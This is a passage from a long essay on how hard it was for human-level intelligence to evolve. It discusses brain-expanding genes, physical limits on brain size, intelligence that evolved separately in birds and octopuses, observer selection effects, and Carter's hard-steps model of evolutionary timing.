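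Huttner also said that such point mutations "occur relatively frequently", according to Progress Educational Trust's *Human gene triggers bigger brain in monkeys*. This is true of single-base changes as a group, but any particular one is rare. A given base changes in roughly one in 100 million copies per generation. In a population of 10,000, a change that gives a 1 percent advantage would take an average of about 250,000 generations, or almost six million years, to arise and spread. Our ancestors' brains could not have tripled in four million years if each increase had depended on one particular base. To match the fossil record, useful variants must have arisen at a rate of about 1.4 in a million, so a change must have been useful at something like 140 bases, which is plausible.

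NOTCH2NL is a family of three working genes that also arose through duplication. According to *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications*, they make progenitors produce more progenitors and turn into neurons later. *The Control of Cortical Folding* reports that people missing the stretch of chromosome 1 that contains these genes tend to have small heads, and people with an extra copy tend to have large ones. Other genes lie in the same stretch, so NOTCH2NL is only a likely cause.

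A mutation that adds neurons may arise easily but still reduce fitness, unless other changes keep growth under control. *Evolution of Human Brain Size-Associated NOTCH2NL Genes Proceeds toward Reduced Protein Levels* links gains and losses of the stretch of DNA containing the NOTCH2NL genes to neurological disorders. It also reports that the genes have evolved to produce less protein, which suggests that selection has restrained their effect.

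### Limits on size and speed

In a larger brain, signals have farther to travel along axons, the long fibres that connect neurons. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* reports that doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but makes signals only about 40 percent faster.

If a brain doubles in width, its volume grows eightfold. For signals to cross it as quickly as before, they must travel twice as fast, so the axons must be about four times as wide. Each axon is also twice as long, so it fills 32 times the volume and uses eight times the energy, and the wiring would soon crowd out the rest of the brain.

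Large brains limit their wiring through slower communication and fewer direct connections. They also have more specialised areas, so most signals travel only a short distance. Even so, white matter, which consists mainly of axons, takes up a greater share of larger brains.

Smaller neurons would shorten the distances, but axons can't become much thinner. Neurons signal through tiny channels in their membranes, and heat sometimes opens one by accident. In a very thin axon, a single open channel can set off a false signal. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that axons become too noisy at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres. The brain's thinnest axons probably already produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100 a second.

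These limits may help explain why elephants, with their large and widely spaced neurons, are not more intelligent than we are. But they can't explain why most animals have brains much smaller than ours, because human brains work under the same physical laws. Even for brains larger than ours, Laughlin expects diminishing returns instead of a hard limit.

Scientific American also suggests that evolution may have little left to improve. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth points out that the circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory of events have the same basic arrangement in honeybees, octopuses, crows and intelligent mammals. Even if that arrangement is close to the best possible, its neurons could still use less energy, as birds' neurons do.

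### Cheaper neurons in birds

*Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* compared six mammal species and found that energy use per neuron was nearly constant. If this were true of all animals, a brain's energy use would grow in proportion to its number of neurons, and no change in design could reduce the energy needed per neuron.

*Avian neurons consume three times less glucose than mammalian neurons* (von Eugen, Endepols and colleagues, 2022) used PET scans to measure glucose use in the brains of awake and anaesthetised pigeons. It estimated that a pigeon neuron uses about a third as much glucose as the average mammalian neuron. Pigeon neurons are smaller, so they should use less, but Onur Güntürkün, who led the research group, says in Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Clever birds have cheap neurons* (2022) that the difference is too great for size alone to explain. Birds'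 warmer bodies and the layout of their brains may contribute, but nobody knows the full mechanism.

Neuroscience News' *Bird Neurons Use Three Times Less Glucose Than Mammalian Neurons* reports that a pigeon neuron uses 1.86 billionths of a micromole of glucose per minute. At that rate, a human brain's 86 billion neurons would use about 160 kilocalories a day, roughly half of the 300 to 375 that the brain actually uses. The saving of 140 to 215 kilocalories would cover much of the extra 200 to 250 that our brain needs compared with a great ape's. This comparison is rough because neurons in a brain the size of ours would need longer axons than a pigeon's and would probably use more energy.

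The high energy use of mammalian brains seems to be partly the result of poor design. Mammals and birds have evolved separately for a very long time, and neurons use more energy in every mammal researchers have measured than they do in pigeons.

How much of mammals' higher energy use per neuron is a failure of evolution depends on how birds save energy. If bird brains use less because birds' bodies are warmer, a mammal that evolved a warmer body might use more extra energy on heating than its brain saved. Neurons that use less energy may also process less information. The performance of crows and parrots makes a large loss of ability unlikely, but the team measured only pigeons, and other birds' neurons may use more energy. Even with neurons that used less energy, large-brained animals would still need years to learn how to use their brains.

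### Is more tissue enough?

The number of neurons in the cortex predicts intelligence fairly well. Humans have about three times as many as elephants, and probably two to three times as many as chimpanzees. Slate Star Codex's *Neurons And Intelligence* describes a survey in which AI Impacts asked people to rate the intelligence of animals from descriptions of their behaviour, without knowing which animals they were. Respondents rated birds about as intelligent as primates with similar numbers of neurons. The survey is weak evidence, because it rests on people's impressions of written lists of behaviours.

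Crows are an exception to the link between neuron count and intelligence. They do about as well as chimpanzees on many tests with less than a billion neurons in the pallium, compared with an estimated 5 to 7 billion in a chimpanzee's cortex. Pilot whales seem less intelligent than their neuron count would predict. One study put their cortical neurons at about 37 billion, more than twice as many as ours, but the count may be wrong, or whales may have abilities that nobody has tested. Ursula Dicke and Gerhard Roth, whom Slate Star Codex quotes, get a better match with intelligence by also considering how tightly neurons are packed and how fast signals travel, both of which put whales at a disadvantage. So a working design for intelligence requires more than a large number of neurons.

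Human brains also differ from those of other apes in their connections. *Evolution of Glutamate Metabolism via GLUD2 Enhances Lactate-Dependent Synaptic Plasticity* reports that a larger share of neurons in the human cortex project over long distances, and that the cortex's main type of neuron has more branches and denser contact points. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* proposes that changes in the network of connections explain how a few genetic differences could have such a large effect on human thought. If this hypothesis is correct, the organisation of the human brain may also have been easy to evolve from that of an ape's brain.

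Researchers disagree even about the prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is important for planning. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* cites estimates that it makes up nearly 30 percent of the neocortex in humans and 17 percent in chimpanzees. However, *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (Neuroscience News, 2016) describes a study from that year that found the region's share of cortical neurons had not increased in human evolution. Both findings could be right, because a region can take up a larger share of the cortex without containing a larger share of its neurons.

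The best-known evidence that human brain wiring uses extra energy comes from *An energy costly architecture of neuromodulators for human brain evolution and cognition* (Castrillon, Epp and colleagues, 2023). The team scanned 30 people to measure glucose use across the cortex and how closely each area's activity matched the rest. For the same amount of shared activity, networks at the front and sides of the brain that support planning and attention used up to 67 percent more energy than networks for sensation and movement. The team attributes the difference to neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that adjust how neurons respond to other signals.

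An article in The Conversation argued that this extra energy use helps explain why larger brains are so rare. But Castrillon and colleagues found that the human brain as a whole uses only as much energy as expected for its size. Areas that differ most in size between chimpanzees and humans tended to use more energy, but this relationship accounts for only about 9 percent of the variation between areas, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance when the team removed outliers. The team also didn't measure energy use in chimpanzees, which might show the same pattern.

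Extra neurons may partly organise themselves. *Human‐specific ARHGAP11B ensures human‐like basal progenitor levels* cites work in which mice with the gene had a larger cortex and better cognitive abilities. *Human SERPINA3 induces neocortical folding and improves cognitive ability in mice* reports similar results with the human version of another gene, and the extra neurons lasted into adulthood. In these mice, adding one gene produced extra neurons that the brain could apparently use. Herculano-Houzel suggests that ability may rise much faster than the number of neurons, because neurons work in combination, and that a large brain may be able to do much more once it passes a threshold. If so, tripling an ape's brain might have produced much of human intelligence without any new organisation.

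So growing more cortex seems easy for a primate, but nobody knows how much reorganisation it takes to turn that cortex into human intelligence. No living primate has a brain as large as ours without also having our pattern of connections, so comparing species can't separate the effects of size and organisation. Raising apes with an experimentally enlarged cortex might separate them, but the ethical concerns that limited the marmoset study to fetuses would be even more serious for apes.

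## Independent origins of animal intelligence

Several non-primate animals solve new problems well, and some have brains organised very differently from ours. If intelligence were extremely hard to design, it probably would not have evolved several times.

### Why other lineages are better evidence than our own

Our ancestors must have had every trait that human-level intelligence requires, so we can learn little from the flexible minds of apes about how hard such minds are to evolve. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that our existence doesn't require these traits to have evolved independently in other lineages. If ape-like intelligence had needed extraordinary luck, we would expect to find it only in our own lineage.

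This weakens the earlier calculation, which counted great apes, corvids and parrots as three origins where only 0.1 were expected. The apes belong to our own branch, so only the other two origins count. That raises the probability from one in 6,500 to about one in 210. If the two origins were independent, this is still strong evidence against such extreme difficulty.

How independent the origins of intelligence were depends on what each animal inherited from its last common ancestor with humans. The dates below for these ancestors come from Shulman and Bostrom for elephants and octopuses, and from Güntürkün and colleagues for birds.

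| Animals | Last ancestor shared with humans | That ancestor's nervous system |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | About 6 million years ago | An ape's brain |
| Toothed whales, including dolphins | Somewhat under 100 million years ago | A small mammal's brain, with a layered neocortex |
| Elephants | About 100 million years ago | A small mammal's brain, with a layered neocortex |
| Crows and parrots | About 324 million years ago | An early land vertebrate's brain, with a pallium but no six-layered neocortex |
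| Octopuses | At least 560 million years ago | Extremely primitive, in a tiny worm-like animal |

### Great apes, crows and parrots

One standard test is to hide an object in a container, move the container out of sight and see whether the animal can work out where the object has gone. *Oriental pied hornbills (Anthracoceros albirostris) solve invisible displacement tasks* reports that great apes are the only non-human primates that have convincingly passed. Most of the parrots and corvids tested also pass, and hornbills, which belong to another group of birds, can pass too.

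Crows and ravens also do well on tests of planning. Güntürkün and colleagues describe an experiment in which ravens passed up a small reward for a tool or token that they used the next day to get a larger reward. In another, New Caledonian crows planned a series of steps while keeping track of tools they couldn't see. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (Pika, Sima and colleagues, 2020) reports that ravens matched chimpanzees and orangutans on a set of tests designed for primates, except in spatial skills.

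This evidence is fairly new. *Why are ravens smart?* describes a literature search by the biologist Bernd Heinrich that found more than 1,000 reports of clever ravens, all but one of them anecdotes. Controlled experiments have become common only in the past three decades.

*Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity* raises the more serious problem that researchers have often tested each species on its own speciality, such as tool use in New Caledonian crows and hiding food in scrub jays. Good results might reflect specialised skills instead of general intelligence, and there is no equivalent of an IQ test that works across species. Even the crow Betty, who bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food, belonged to a species that makes tools in the wild.

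Güntürkün and colleagues point to two reviews in which corvids, parrots and primates performed about equally well. One review covered eight kinds of mental ability and the other 28, which makes it unlikely that these birds excel at only one or two tasks. But the reviews combine results from many species, so they don't show that any one species has all the abilities.

### Elephants, toothed whales and octopuses

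The experimental evidence for the other candidates is thinner. Shulman and Bostrom cite a review arguing that elephants are comparable to great apes because they use tools, have a sense of number, show empathy and recognise themselves in mirrors. In the best-known mirror experiment, however, just one of three elephants touched a mark on her head that she could see only in the mirror. Recognising oneself is also a different ability from solving a new problem.

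*Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* credits elephants, whales and some birds with ape-like traits, including grief, compassion, envy and an abstract grasp of number. Only the grasp of number is close to problem-solving, and observers can easily read emotions into an animal's behaviour. Trained dolphins have done well in some demanding experiments, such as following instructions in which the order of the gestures changes the meaning, but very few animals have taken part.

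Octopuses have more nervous tissue for their body size than fishes or reptiles. Shulman and Bostrom cite studies of their memory, visual communication and tool use. The best-known tool users carry halves of coconut shells across the sea floor and later shelter in them, but a fairly fixed habit could produce this behaviour. Researchers also have few octopus results that are directly comparable with those from apes.

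Crows and parrots are the best test of whether ape-like intelligence evolved more than once. Octopuses would be the most informative case, because they share so few inherited traits with us, but the evidence that they match apes is the weakest.

### Four features that evolved twice

Güntürkün and colleagues looked for features that the brains of clever birds and clever mammals share but did not inherit from their common ancestor. They propose four:

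- Both have many associative neurons in the pallium, which lie between the areas that process the senses and those that control movement. Crows have twice as many as ostriches, although an ostrich's brain is 2.5 times as large.
- Both have an area that does the work of the prefrontal cortex. In birds it is at the back of the pallium, and its neurons respond to abstract rules and to numbers, including zero.
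- Both have a dense supply of dopamine to their associative areas, which signals when an action has succeeded.
- Both hold information in working memory through short bursts of activity instead of a constant signal. Researchers have recorded such bursts in crows as well as monkeys.

Güntürkün and colleagues suggest that these features may be "hard to replace", meaning that complex thought might not be possible without them. If they are right, there may be few workable designs for intelligence, since evolution arrived at the same four features twice. But the repetition also shows that natural selection was able to find this design, which counts against a separate part of design difficulty, that workable designs are hard to find.

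Bird and mammal brains also differ in ways that suggest more than one brain design can support intelligence. The area that birds use for planning has no cortical layers, so complex thought doesn't require them. Mammals turn recent experiences into lasting memories partly through a connection between the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex. Birds lack that connection, yet the best memory performance recorded in non-human animals comes from birds that hide food.

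Güntürkün and colleagues call their list speculative. Pigeons share several of the features but learn more slowly than crows and need more examples to grasp an abstract rule, so those features may be necessary but can't be sufficient on their own. Crocodiles have a tiny version of the bird planning area, which suggests that crows and parrots both inherited it from an ancestor older than birds. Crow and parrot intelligence may therefore not have fully independent origins, even if both evolved independently of ours.

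### Did the circuits evolve separately?

In the 1960s, Harvey Karten described similar circuits for processing sensory information in birds and mammals. *Functional constraints in the evolution of brain circuits* explains that he took them to be homologous, meaning both groups inherited them from a common ancestor. If he was right, part of what looks like convergent evolution would be shared inheritance.

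Two papers published in *Science* in February 2025 tested this idea by studying how the circuits develop. *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, 2025) compared chicks, mice and geckos. In all three, one type of neuron receives signals from the senses, a second combines them and a third sends the result out of the pallium. To find out when each type appears, the researchers used a chemical to mark newly formed cells in chick embryos at three stages of development.

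The chick and mouse circuits form in different orders and in different parts of the embryo. In one of the two chick circuits, the neurons that receive signals form first, while in mice other neurons of the cortex form before them. The team also compared gene activity in individual cells. Inhibitory neurons, which quiet other neurons, were much the same in chicks and mice, but most excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, were different. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that the circuits evolved separately.

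That conclusion depends partly on counting two circuits as homologous only if they also develop in the same way. Some biologists would instead count cells with matching gene activity as homologous wherever they form. The geckos also complicate the conclusion, because one of their circuits forms in the mammalian order and another in an order like the chick's, so the common ancestor may have had the beginnings of both.

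In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (2025), Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues compared cells from chickens, mice and reptiles and also found that most inhibitory neurons were shared. But some excitatory neurons in the bird pallium resembled those in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex. Heidelberg University's *Complex Evolution* (2025) reports that these neurons probably have a common origin, and describes a mix of conservation, divergence and convergence. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues noticed the same resemblance, but in neurons outside the main three-part circuit.

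Both studies used chickens, and the first examined circuits that process sensory information. The results are good evidence that evolution can assemble similar sensory circuits in more than one way, but they don't show how crows or parrots became cleverer than chickens.

### How well the two designs work

AI Impacts surveyed animal intelligence to learn whether the structure of mammalian brains produces more intelligence than that of bird brains with the same number of neurons. If primates did much better than birds, intelligence would seem to depend on an unusually good design. If birds did equally well, there would be at least two good designs, and working brains might be fairly easy to evolve once an animal has enough neurons.

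The researchers paired each of two monkeys with a parrot that has a similar number of neurons. The squirrel monkey and the blue-and-yellow macaw have just over 3 billion each, and the owl monkey and the grey parrot have about half as many. The 83 raters gave higher ratings to the two animals with more neurons, mainly because both use tools in the wild, and favoured neither the birds nor the primates.

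The survey probably underrates some animals because it covered only behaviour in the wild, which may not reveal all that a species can do. The grey parrot got a low rating, but one called Alex learned in the laboratory to name objects by colour. Matching the animals by total neurons also favours the birds, which have a larger share of their neurons in the pallium. The survey therefore gives weak support to the view that both designs work, and can't show that they work equally well per neuron.

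### Could the luck have come earlier?

In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, a co-author of the first *Science* paper, compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats. The comparison also illustrates the main objection to the argument from repeated origins. Birds and bats evolved flight separately, but their wings both evolved from front limbs inherited from the same ancestor, so we cannot tell from the two kinds of wing whether such limbs were extremely unlikely to evolve.

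Shulman and Bostrom note that eyes evolved many times but always use opsin proteins and some of the same controlling genes. Likewise, all intelligent animals inherited neurons, and their common ancestor may have had some obscure feature that later made intelligence possible. Birds and mammals may also have inherited a way to add neurons. *The evolution of basal progenitors in the developing non-mammalian brain* proposes that the basal progenitors that help expand the cortex may come from a small population of cells in their common ancestor. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues found no clear match in chicks for these mammalian cells, though some chick cells shared a few of their characteristics.

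Birds and mammals may also have inherited some of their mental processes from a common ancestor. Güntürkün and colleagues report that young corvids pass through the same stages as children in learning that hidden objects still exist, and make the same mistakes. Even pigeons and chickens seem to solve problems in ways similar to mammals. Shared ancestry would explain these similarities at least as easily as convergence.

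The need for an early stroke of luck could make intelligence rare among planets, but it is a poor explanation of why intelligence is rare among animals on Earth. If a very unlikely mutation more than 560 million years ago made neurons unusually good at learning, earthworms, snails and fishes would have inherited it as well as octopuses and apes, so the mutation cannot explain why so few of these animals became intelligent.

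The age of the shared ancestor also limits when a lucky hard step could have occurred. In his slides, Shulman argues that clever animals rule out a hard step to their level of intelligence much after the Cambrian, the period when most major animal groups first appear as fossils. This argument depends on octopuses. Without them, the evidence is mainly from birds and mammals, and the hard step could have occurred as late as their last common ancestor, about 324 million years ago. In that case, lizards, turtles and pigeons would have inherited its benefits too.

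The luck could also have been environmental, and Shulman and Bostrom mention Earth's geology and the layout of the Solar System as possible sources. The mass extinction 66 million years ago might be another, if it opened up ways of life in which both birds and mammals benefited from larger brains. In that case, the extinction would have changed the fitness payoff of intelligence, which would not mean that intelligence was hard to design.

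### Could other brains reach the human level?

A brain that works well for a crow might not be a step towards human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with chess programs, which beat people at chess but use methods that can't easily be adapted to other tasks. If only an ape-like brain can be extended to the human level, crows and octopuses are little evidence of how hard it is for human-level intelligence to evolve.

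*Intrinsic negative feedback* argues that human intelligence didn't have to come from an ape's brain, because elephants, whales and birds became ape-like in many ways with other kinds of brain. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* suggests treating human intelligence as one of several cases of convergent evolution, and argues that crows may be as useful for understanding our genus as living apes are. Like early humans, crows are opportunists that spread into new places. These comparisons make it more plausible that other kinds of brain could be extended, but an animal's similarity to apes isn't evidence that it could surpass them.

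No bird has evolved a large brain, so the bird brain's design is untested at that size. Ostriches weigh more than people but have brains of about 40 grams, and the largest known birds, which weighed 600 kilograms, had brains of only 123 grams. These birds couldn't fly, so the need to stay light for flight can't explain their small brains. A larger brain may not have improved their fitness, or the bird brain's design may be hard to enlarge.

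### Why only one species reached the human level

Shulman and Bostrom argue that human-level intelligence could be easy to reach from the level of crows and apes even though only humans have it, because the first species to reach it may prevent a second. Humans have caused mass extinctions and taken over the niche of dominant tool user, so another species would now have trouble following the same path. Most other clever animals could have competed for that niche because they can handle objects well enough to use tools, though whales and dolphins are a likely exception.

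There has also been little time for a second origin. Suppose that human-level intelligence arises on average once every 10 million years when animals as clever as apes and crows are common. The chance of a second origin within 100,000 years of the first is only about 1 percent, even if the first species does nothing to prevent it. We should therefore expect a single origin whether the average wait is 10 million years or far longer.

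Lineweaver bases his contrary argument on the period before humans existed, when they could not have blocked anything. He describes New Zealand, Madagascar, India and South America as natural experiments, because continental drift isolated each for 10 to 100 million years. He counts about half a dozen such experiments, and none produced anything more human-like than what it started with.

The last claim is too strong. South America has capuchin monkeys, which use tools, and New Zealand has the kea, a parrot that can combine information about quantities, physical obstacles and other individuals' preferences to judge what is likely. Their ancestors were already monkeys and parrots, so perhaps only part of their ability evolved in isolation, but they don't support a claim of no progress.

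Human-level intelligence did not evolve on any of the six isolated continents, but six failures rule out only a fairly high chance of success. If each continent had a 10 percent chance, all six would fail about 53 percent of the time; at 40 percent, all six would fail less than 5 percent of the time. Lineweaver's evidence therefore counts against the view that human-level intelligence is almost inevitable given tens of millions of years, but it is compatible with a moderate chance. It also doesn't show whether intelligence failed to evolve because it was hard to design or because it added too little to fitness.

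The isolated continents also had no great apes, so their history is mostly evidence about whether other animals would evolve ape-like intelligence and then surpass it. Those two steps together may take much longer than the second alone. Only a few ape lineages in Africa and Eurasia were in a position to take the second step directly, and one of them did.

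## Evolutionary timing and the bias of being observers

Life has existed on Earth for around four billion years, but human-level intelligence is less than a few million years old. This long wait may not show that intelligence is hard to evolve. Earth is the only planet where we can measure the wait, and we could not measure it if intelligence had not evolved here.

### Why our own existence proves so little

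Planets where intelligence never evolved have nobody to study them, so every civilisation finds that evolution produced it, however unlikely that was. This is an observation selection effect. Sandberg's *Observer selection effects* uses a story from the Second World War to illustrate how a sample can mislead when the failures are missing from it. The statistician Abraham Wald advised the military to armour aircraft where returning planes had no bullet holes, because planes hit in those places had not returned.

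Most other traits don't have this problem. Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* compares intelligence with the sonar of bats and dolphins. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect Earth to have none, so its presence is evidence that it isn't. But we would find human intelligence here however hard it was to evolve.

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this bias, and Shulman and Bostrom explain the two leading approaches with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates 1,000 people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Nobody can see into the other rooms.

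Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, such as all the people in the rooms. Before you know your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. You then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. This was certain if the coin landed heads but had a 1 percent chance if tails, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails.

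The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that your existence is evidence for possibilities with more observers like you, in proportion to their number. Tails is therefore 100 times as likely as heads before you know your room number. Once you learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms, the two are equally likely, because those rooms hold ten people whichever way the coin landed.

Shulman gives an example that makes SIA look natural. A radio show tosses a coin and calls one listener if it lands heads or 100 if it lands tails. If your phone rings, tails is clearly more likely. The dispute is over whether existing is like getting a call, since a listener can notice that they weren't called, but someone who never exists can't notice anything.

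The choice between the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA) makes an enormous difference to what your existence tells you about how easily intelligence evolves. If you apply SSA to the group of all evolved intelligent beings, your existence doesn't favour the theory that intelligence evolves easily over the theory that it is hard to evolve. If you accept SIA, your existence favours a theory on which intelligence evolves on most living planets over one on which it evolves on one in 10^1000, by a factor of about 10^1000. Biological evidence that favoured the hard theory by a factor of 10^24 would only reduce that advantage to about 10^976.

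SIA counts only observers whose evidence matches ours, so it doesn't favour the easiest evolution imaginable. We live on a planet where intelligence took billions of years to evolve, and we see no sign of aliens. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, fewer civilisations might find themselves on a planet as old as ours. Among explanations for why we see no aliens, SIA also favours those in which civilisations are common but seldom spread to other stars.

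Some people reject SIA because it supports such strong conclusions with almost no evidence. Under SIA, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. A LessWrong reader discussing Shulman and Bostrom's paper replied that this only shows the danger of using infinity carelessly. But Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) give a finite example in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*. Under SIA, it would be hard to refute a theory that every planet has an absurdly large number of copies on "other planes".

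For people who accept SIA, the question is nearly settled before they consider any biology. For those who rely on SSA alone, the best evidence comes from things that observers wouldn't necessarily find on their planet, such as intelligence outside their own lineage and the date they evolved. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) discusses an example of the first, the intelligence of birds.

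### Carter's argument from our late arrival

Earth's oceans formed about 4.4 billion years ago, and the brightening Sun will probably make the planet too hot for complex life in about a billion years. Humans therefore appeared roughly four fifths of the way through the period in which they could have.

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that this is a strange coincidence. The lifetime of a star depends on nuclear physics, and the time that evolution needs to produce a scientific civilisation depends on biology. There is no obvious reason why the two should be similar, so Carter considered three possibilities:

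- Evolution typically needs much less time than the planet has. We should then have appeared early, on a young Earth.
- It typically needs about as much time as the planet has. This fits what we see but requires a coincidence.
- It typically needs far more time. Most planets then become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves, and the few civilisations that exist appeared within the time available, often late in it.

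Carter chose the third possibility. Suppose you start out thinking that the typical time could be anything from a million to 10^20 years, with each of the 14 tenfold ranges equally likely. Our late arrival is strong evidence against the three ranges below a billion years, which leaves 11. Ten of those are above ten billion years, so the probability that evolution typically needs more than ten billion years is about 10/11, or 91 percent.

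This result depends on the upper limit. If you had assumed that the typical time could not exceed 10^11 years, only two ranges would remain, and the probability would be about 50 percent. Late arrival is good evidence that intelligence is not very easy to evolve, but it doesn't show whether the typical wait is ten billion years or a trillion times longer.

### Why hard steps look alike

Carter pictured the route to intelligence as a series of steps, most easy and a few hard. Hanson (1998), in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, illustrated the consequences with an example in which someone has to open five locks by trial and error. The locks take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to open. The person has one hour to open all five, and we hear only about people who succeed.

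In one successful run, the times were 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. We could guess that the two shortest times belonged to the two easiest locks, but the other three are too similar for us to tell which lock was which. Even if one of the locks took a million years to open on average, the successful people would still have opened it in 0.2 or 0.3 hours.

The reason is that a very hard lock has almost the same tiny chance of opening in every minute of the hour, so if it does open within the hour, it is about equally likely to do so at any point. Making such a lock harder reduces the number of people who succeed but has almost no effect on when they do.

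When the steps must happen in order, the times of *n* hard steps behave like *n* points dropped at random on a line as long as the habitable period. The points divide the line into *n* + 1 gaps, which have the same average length:

average gap = habitable period / (*n* + 1)

The final gap, the time left after the last step, can be used to estimate the number of steps. If Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years and has 1.1 billion left, the gap is a fifth of the total, so the best guess is four hard steps. The chance that all *n* points fall in the first four fifths of the line is 0.8^*n*.

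| Number of hard steps | Average time left after the last one | Chance of having at least 1.1 billion years left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 billion years | 80 percent |
| 2 | 1.8 billion years | 64 percent |
| 4 | 1.1 billion years | 41 percent |
| 7 | 0.7 billion years | 21 percent |
| 12 | 0.4 billion years | 7 percent |
| 100 | 0.05 billion years | 2 in 10 billion |

The estimated number of hard steps depends on climate models of how long Earth will stay habitable. Carter first proposed one or two, because he thought Earth would stay habitable for as long as the Sun burned steadily, which would leave several billion years. Published estimates of the time left now range from about 0.8 to 1.9 billion years, which puts the best guess at two to six steps. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention an analysis in which as many as 12 remained plausible.

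The limit is useful because it excludes one kind of extreme difficulty. If the path from the first cells to humans had required a hundred unlikely steps, we should expect to have appeared just before the Earth became too hot for life.

The limit is stricter for short periods. If the last hard step produced human intelligence, the earlier ones fall at random in the 4.4 billion years before it. With seven hard steps, the chance that any of the other six falls in the six million years since our common ancestor with chimpanzees is about 6 × 6 million / 4.4 billion, or 0.8 percent. Shulman and Bostrom therefore infer that at most one hard step occurred in that time, which is consistent with the fairly gradual growth of hominin brains.

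Shulman thinks more than one hard step since the first primates is also unlikely. If the first primates lived 60 million years ago, the same calculation gives an 8 percent chance of a second hard step since then. For the 540 million years since the start of the Cambrian, it gives 54 percent. The timing is therefore good evidence against a series of improbable changes between apes and humans, but weak evidence against such a series earlier in the evolution of animal brains. It is also compatible with a single hard step after the chimpanzee split, even an almost impossibly hard one.

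An asteroid might wipe out the only organisms that had passed a hard step, and life would then have to pass it again. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall added such disasters to Carter's model in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*. On planets where intelligence evolves, hard steps may then follow one another more quickly, because a long gap gives a disaster time to undo earlier steps. If so, Carter's model would underestimate the number of hard steps, though Shulman and Bostrom expect the error to be modest at plausible rates of disaster.

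### Estimating how hard the steps were

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues chose four steps in advance and used their dates to estimate how long each would take on average. The steps were the origin of life, the origin of eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus), sexual reproduction, and intelligence with language. Before using the dates, they gave equal probability to every order of magnitude for each step's average time, from a few minutes (about how long fast-growing bacteria take to divide) to 10^19 years. They then updated these probabilities using the dates, allowing for our being able to observe only a history in which all four steps happened in time.

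| Chance of completing all four steps while Earth is habitable | Probability before using the dates | Probability after using the dates |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100 | 18 percent | 0.03 percent |
| More than 1 in a trillion | 39 percent | 1.4 percent |
| More than 1 in 10^24 | 71 percent | 11 percent |

The observable universe has roughly 10^24 stars, so on these figures we are probably alone in it, if intelligence elsewhere needs similar steps. The exact figures depend on uncertain dates. With earlier dates for the origins of life and sex, the figure in the first row rises to 0.27 percent.

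The dates can rule out fast rates but not slow ones. A step that took a billion years is unlikely to have an average time of 100 million, but every very slow rate fits the dates equally well. The wider the range of extreme waiting times you consider possible at the start, the more probable such times are at the end. In a version with three steps, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues would have had to limit the average times to 40 billion years to leave even a 10 percent probability that intelligence had more than a one in ten chance of evolving on Earth.

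They consider such a limit unreasonable because a step might need many separate features to arise together by chance. If it needed 80 features, each with an even chance of being right, the chance of getting them all at once would be about one in 10^24. They suggest that language might have needed a combination of gene variants that were useless individually. Other researchers they cite think that language evolved gradually under natural selection, which would not have required such a lucky combination. The most pessimistic results therefore depend on assuming that intelligence might be extraordinarily hard to evolve, which is the point at issue.

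Later discoveries could contradict the conclusion. Evidence that any step evolved a second time, independently, would rule out the slowest rates for that step. Multicellularity has evolved more than 40 times, which rules out the slowest rates for it.

Planets around red dwarfs, small dim stars that can last a trillion years, offer another test of the hard-steps model. The chance of passing several hard steps rises steeply with the time available. For four steps, a period 100 times as long raises it by a factor of up to 100^4, or 100 million. If these planets were as suitable for life as Earth, nearly all civilisations should have arisen on them, yet we orbit a much shorter-lived star. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that red dwarfs are less habitable than the Sun by a factor of more than 10,000. Evidence that planets around red dwarfs are good places for complex life would count against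 the model.

### Did evolution have to wait for the planet?

Carter rejected the idea that intelligence evolves easily, because he could think of nothing that would have delayed it. In *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) argue that Earth's environment caused the delay. Oxygen became abundant enough to support humans only in the past 800 million years or so. Humans therefore could not have existed for about four fifths of the time since the oceans formed, however easy their brains were to design. An earlier version of the paper (2024) describes humans as having evolved "on time", neither early nor late.

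Mills and colleagues also doubt that an evolutionary step was improbable just because it seems to have happened only once. Other lineages may have taken the same step and then died out without leaving recognisable fossils. More than a billion years ago, the ancestors of plants and many algae acquired photosynthesis by taking in bacteria, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. But an amoeba, *Paulinella*, did something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had died out in the distant past, we would probably never have learned of them.

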